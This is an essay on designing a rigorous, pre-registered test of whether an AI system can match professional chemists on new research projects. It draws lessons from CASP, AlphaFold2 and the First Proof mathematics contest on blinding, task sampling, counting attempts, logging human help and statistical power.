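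Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* quotes Moult telling reporters, "In some sense the problem is solved." The field accepted a fairly narrow claim. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) says about two thirds of the predictions scored above 90, and the result covers single proteins, not the complexes they form. Lupas and colleagues add that a static shape doesn't show how a protein moves or what it binds to. They dismiss as semantics the objection that solving the problem requires understanding it.

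Some people were less impressed at first. Blopig, a research group's blog, used a different measure, in which a few badly misplaced sections can ruin a good model's score. By that measure, only 36% of AlphaFold2's top predictions were within 2 ångströms. The argument might have lasted much longer if the field had not settled on its main measure two decades earlier. CASP's assessors may add new measures, but where possible they also report results on the old ones, so that everyone can see the effect of the change.

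Much of CASP's design would work for open-ended research: unpublished tasks, judges who don't know whose work they are reading, many competitors, and an extra check of whether somebody can use the result. But a battery project has no existing experimental answer to compare with the AI's. CASP also provides little evidence about autonomy, since *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* notes that DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 in the category for human groups rather than the one for automatic servers.

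### Agreeing on the test

Suppose a company claims that its system can carry out follow-up projects in computational battery chemistry about as well as professional chemists, and a sceptic doubts it. Before anyone sees a project, the company and the sceptic give a third party a document that specifies the version of the system, the kind of project, the budget, the pass mark and the grounds for throwing out a faulty task. In it, each side also states what it will concede after each possible result. Neither can then change the test without everyone noticing.

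*First Proof Second Batch* did part of this. Before the testing, contributors wrote down how hard and how novel they thought their own solutions were. Richard Schwartz, who had adapted his problem from one he had already solved in print, wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" if the AI found a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. If he had first mentioned this condition after seeing their answers, it would have sounded like an excuse.

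The pass mark also needs a rule for borderline cases. Referees for *First Proof Second Batch* were told to call an error minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to correct it without anyone checking the correction. For the battery projects, referees could decide whether they would spend their own laboratory's money on the next step the report recommends. Where there is an official answer, there should also be a way to appeal against it. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes a protein from the 2020 contest for which AlphaFold2's prediction helped researchers revise the experimental structure.

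### Choosing the projects

The projects should be new, so that the system can't have read the answers, and neither side should be able to choose projects that favor it. A third party could ask thirty laboratories for every follow-up project they plan to start in the next six months, keep the list secret, and draw projects from it at random.

Existing contests don't sample this way. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, CASP's organisers choose proteins that stretch current methods, and a new structure picked at random would usually be easier. In First Proof's second round, contributors first tried their problems on several AI models, and none of those models had solved any of the ten problems the organisers used. Choosing hard problems is a good way to find out what AI can't do, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how often AI would succeed at ordinary work.

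First Proof also has useful rules against leaks. Contributors could not discuss their problems with an AI system unless the provider kept no data, and they agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. To catch a system that answers from memory, the battery test could add a few projects whose data files have the evidence removed or reversed.

### Giving people the same work

A convincing test would also have working chemists attempt the projects without having seen them before. This would answer both a sceptic who dismisses the human standard as too low and a company that complains no chemist would have passed either. *Into the Unknown* lacked this comparison, and First Proof has only a partial one. Mathematicians had solved all its problems, because the organisers accepted only problems with solutions. One pair needed four or five months, and another team took a few hours. A fair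 comparison would also include problems that mathematicians tried and gave up on.

An equal budget is hard to define. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, GPT-6 Astra got seven of the ten problems right for $36 in total, which wouldn't buy much of a mathematician's time. The sensible course is to give the chemists and the AI whatever each would normally use, up to a limit fixed in advance, and publish what each project cost.

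### Hiding the author from the judges

Referees should get the chemists' reports and the AI's mixed together, in the same format and without names, and guess whether a chemist or the AI wrote each one. If they guess right far more than half the time, the reports weren't really anonymous, and prejudice in either direction might have affected the marks. First Proof's referees saw animal names in place of the systems' names, but they knew an AI had written everything they marked.

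The referees should be human, at least for now. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes tests at Britain's AI Security Institute in which models wrote instructions for genetically modifying a petunia and another model marked them. Experts checked a small sample of the instructions that the AI marker had judged workable, and downgraded more than 70% of them. The AI marker had often passed instructions that didn't name the piece of DNA that would carry the new gene, although the rubric required it. The models in that test are old, but the result is a good reason to check an AI marker against experts before relying on it.

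### Counting every attempt

If a system has a 20% chance of completing a project, and its makers run it five times and submit the best attempt, they have a 67% chance of submitting a success. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems in the first round, people picked the best of a few attempts for the company to present. A buyer who runs the system five times might not be able to tell which report to believe, and an AI may not be able to either. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that when coding agents tried to predict protein structures, they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

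CASP lets each group submit five models but concentrates on the one the group ranks first. Until its sixth round, a similar contest for predicting the structure of molecular crystals accepted three main predictions per molecule. *Report on the sixth blind test of organic crystal structure prediction methods* calls this an arbitrary cut-off for success, and the organisers replaced it with a ranked list of up to 100. The number of predictions counted makes a big difference. A correct structure in 80th place may interest a specialist, but a chemist who can make only five compounds a year would not get that far down the list.

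In the battery test, the system should submit one report for each project, and every project it attempts should count. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports results this way. An agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. The success rates are only 2.5% and 9%, but readers know how many problems the agent attempted.

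Scoring should penalize confidently wrong reports more than reports that admit defeat. First Proof introduced negative marks in its third round to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Suppose a correct report earns one point and a wrong one loses c points. A system then gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3. A three-point penalty seems about right for chemistry, where a wrong recommendation can waste weeks in the laboratory.

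### Recording the help

The third party should run the system itself and log everything that people type. In First Proof's first round, companies ran their own models, and OpenAI said it had sometimes suggested that a model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier (quoted in the introduction to Kolda's essay). The organisers have run the later rounds themselves and published the logs. Mossel would also want the training data, but that is unnecessary if the projects are new. OpenAI's October release falls far short of this standard, because only ten of the 372 results came with prompts, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

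A log shows how much help people gave a system, but not how much it needed. Measuring that requires repeating the same project with less help. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with 60 research projects in 11 fields. On average, 18 combinations of model and software scored 51 points with a full account of the method, 29 with only the general method, and 27 with just the goal and the data. Choosing a method was apparently less of a problem for the systems than turning it into a series of working steps, which is also a large part of what a supervisor teaches a new doctoral student.

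### Letting outsiders repeat it

A second group should be able to run the same version of the system on a fresh set of projects, so the company would have to keep that version available, perhaps for a year. The company should also agree to let the organisers publish any result, good or bad. CASP names the best performers even if they entered anonymously, but groups that do badly can usually stay anonymous. Under a similar rule, a company could enter several times and talk about only its best year.

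For some of the projects, a laboratory should then make the compound that the report recommends and measure it. This would be the equivalent of Lupas's membrane protein. Testing every compound would be too expensive, so the third party should choose the projects at random after the reports are in.

### How many projects are enough?

Small tests leave room for very different conclusions. In *Into the Unknown*, no agent met every condition on any of the 15 projects. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible for one of those agents, solve

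(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.18. In other words, an agent that succeeds 18% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing all 15. The result is strong evidence against a claim that the agent succeeds half the time, but it can't refute a claim of one in ten.

High scores on small tests are also imprecise. First Proof reports that the best system in October got nine of ten problems right. If the ten were a random sample of such problems, the system's true success rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%.

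A claim of parity with people needs far more projects, because both rates are uncertain. If people pass a share p₁ of n tasks and the AI passes a share p₂ of another n, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

| Tasks for each side | People pass | AI passes | 95% interval for AI minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 58 | −16 to +12 points |
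| 1,000 | 600 | 580 | −6 to +2 points |

A company with the first result could truthfully say it found no significant difference between its system and professional chemists. But the AI might still be 16 points worse, a gap any employer would notice. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show parity, because a very small test is likely to miss even a large gap.

The two sides should instead agree beforehand on the largest shortfall they would still call parity. If they choose 10 points, the first result does not show parity but the second does, because even the low end of its range is a shortfall of only 6 points. If they choose 5 points, 1,000 tasks each are too few to show parity with these scores. If the AI and the chemists both truly pass 60% of the time, the test would need about 380 projects on each side for an 80% chance of showing parity within 10 points, and about 1,500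 for 5 points.

Giving both sides the same projects can reduce these numbers, because an unusually hard project then affects both. Suppose the chemists pass 60 of 100 projects and the AI passes 58, with different results on only 20. The interval for the difference narrows to about −11 to +7 points. At that rate of disagreement, about 160 projects would be enough for the 10-point test. The two sides might well differ more often, since even two chemists wouldn't pass exactly the same projects.

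### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, a practice promoted by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people who disagree design a study together. Each side writes down what it expects to happen and which results would change its mind. They look for tasks on which their predictions differ, and a neutral person runs the study. The sides then publish the results together, with separate comments if they still disagree.

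The discussion can be useful even before the test starts, because it shows whether the two sides expect different results. A philosopher who shares Feser's view might predict the same success rate as the company and still deny that the system is doing science. The two sides would then disagree about what "science" means, so they could save money by not running the test.

If both sides design the test together, it is also harder for either to complain afterwards. If the critics of Apple's puzzle study had helped to design it, they would have objected to the limit on answer length before it began. But each side has a reason to reject any task on which it might lose. One solution is to let each side choose half of the tasks and to report the results for each half separately.

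First Proof has moved some way in this direction. After the first round, OpenAI said its process had not been as clean as it would like and that it looked forward to discussing a more rigorous test with the organisers. OpenAI then entered the second round under the organisers' rules. But the organisers designed that round themselves, and nobody asked a company and a committed sceptic to sign the same set of predictions.

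### Does AI help scientists?

Many studies cited in this dispute are about whether scientists do better work with AI. The best way to find out is a controlled study, which Pencharz and colleagues call a human uplift study. Researchers give one group of people a language model and the internet, and another group the internet alone. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, sometimes several weeks. If researchers assign people at random, a large enough difference in the results is probably due to the AI.

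The size of the benefit people get from an AI doesn't show whether the AI could do the work by itself. Spreadsheets have made chemists far more productive, but they can't do chemistry on their own. A capable AI might also produce only a small benefit, because the people in the study may have ignored good advice or not known what to ask.

The battery test could answer both questions by adding a third group, so that some projects go to chemists alone, some to the AI alone and some to chemists who use the AI. If chemists with the AI did much better than the AI alone, the chemists would be contributing something the AI lacks, and the logs might show what. If they did no better, a laboratory would have to question whether to pay chemists to work on this kind of project.

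### What it would cost

The human work would cost more than running the AI. Suppose the test uses 160 projects, each takes a chemist two weeks, and three referees each spend a day on every one of the 320 reports. One person would need nearly seven years to do the chemists' work and more than four to do the refereeing. At $150,000 a year, that is about $1.7 million, not including the cost of making any compounds. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark took more than 31,000 hours of human work to build, or about 17 years for one person. OpenAI spent several million dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem alone, so the leading companies could easily afford such a test.

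It would be better if the companies whose systems are tested weren't the only ones paying for the test. First Proof takes unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests, but *First Proof Second Batch* says that none of the money goes to the editors or directors. CASP has had the same difficulty. A forum post by boboviz (2025) quotes a STAT report that Google DeepMind had agreed to a one-time gift that would support the contest for about 12 months. Several companies could pay into a common fund, so that no single company could end the contest by withdrawing.

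### The claim that takes years to judge

All of this tests whether an AI can complete projects that scientists have chosen. Testing whether it can do a scientist's job would mean giving it that job. Ten AI systems and ten newly hired chemists might each get a modest budget, access to the same laboratory and three years to work on whatever battery chemistry problems they thought worthwhile. In the second year, somebody would tell each of them about a real error in their earlier work, to see whether they corrected it and worked out what else it affected. At the end, a committee would decide which of the twenty deserved another three years.

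Ten AI systems and ten chemists are far too few to support a claim of parity. If the committee renewed six posts in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in renewal rates would run from about −43 to +43 percentage points. Hiding which candidates were AI systems would also be nearly impossible, because colleagues would meet the chemists in person.

The models would be out of date long before the committee met. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's entry in First Proof went from five correct answers to seven, while the cost fell from $117 to $36. It seems fair to let the company upgrade its system during the three years, because the chemists will be learning too. But then the test evaluates a service that the company maintains, and every upgrade has to be logged in case somebody uses one to slip in help with the project.

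Choosing good questions would be the hardest part to score. First Proof says it has no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful new definitions, even in mathematics, where proofs are easy to mark. Some goals would be even harder to test. King describes the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, but Nobel committees often wait decades to see which discoveries mattered.

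An employer can hire a junior chemist for a year and then decide whether to keep her. A laboratory could do the same with an AI system. If the laboratory had seen all of the system's work, including the failures, and paid for a second year out of its own budget, that would be evidence that the system can do a professional scientist's job. The evidence would be weak if the system was so cheap that the laboratory risked little by keeping it. The laboratory should therefore also say, before it sees the bill, whether it would have paid a chemist's salary for the same year's work.
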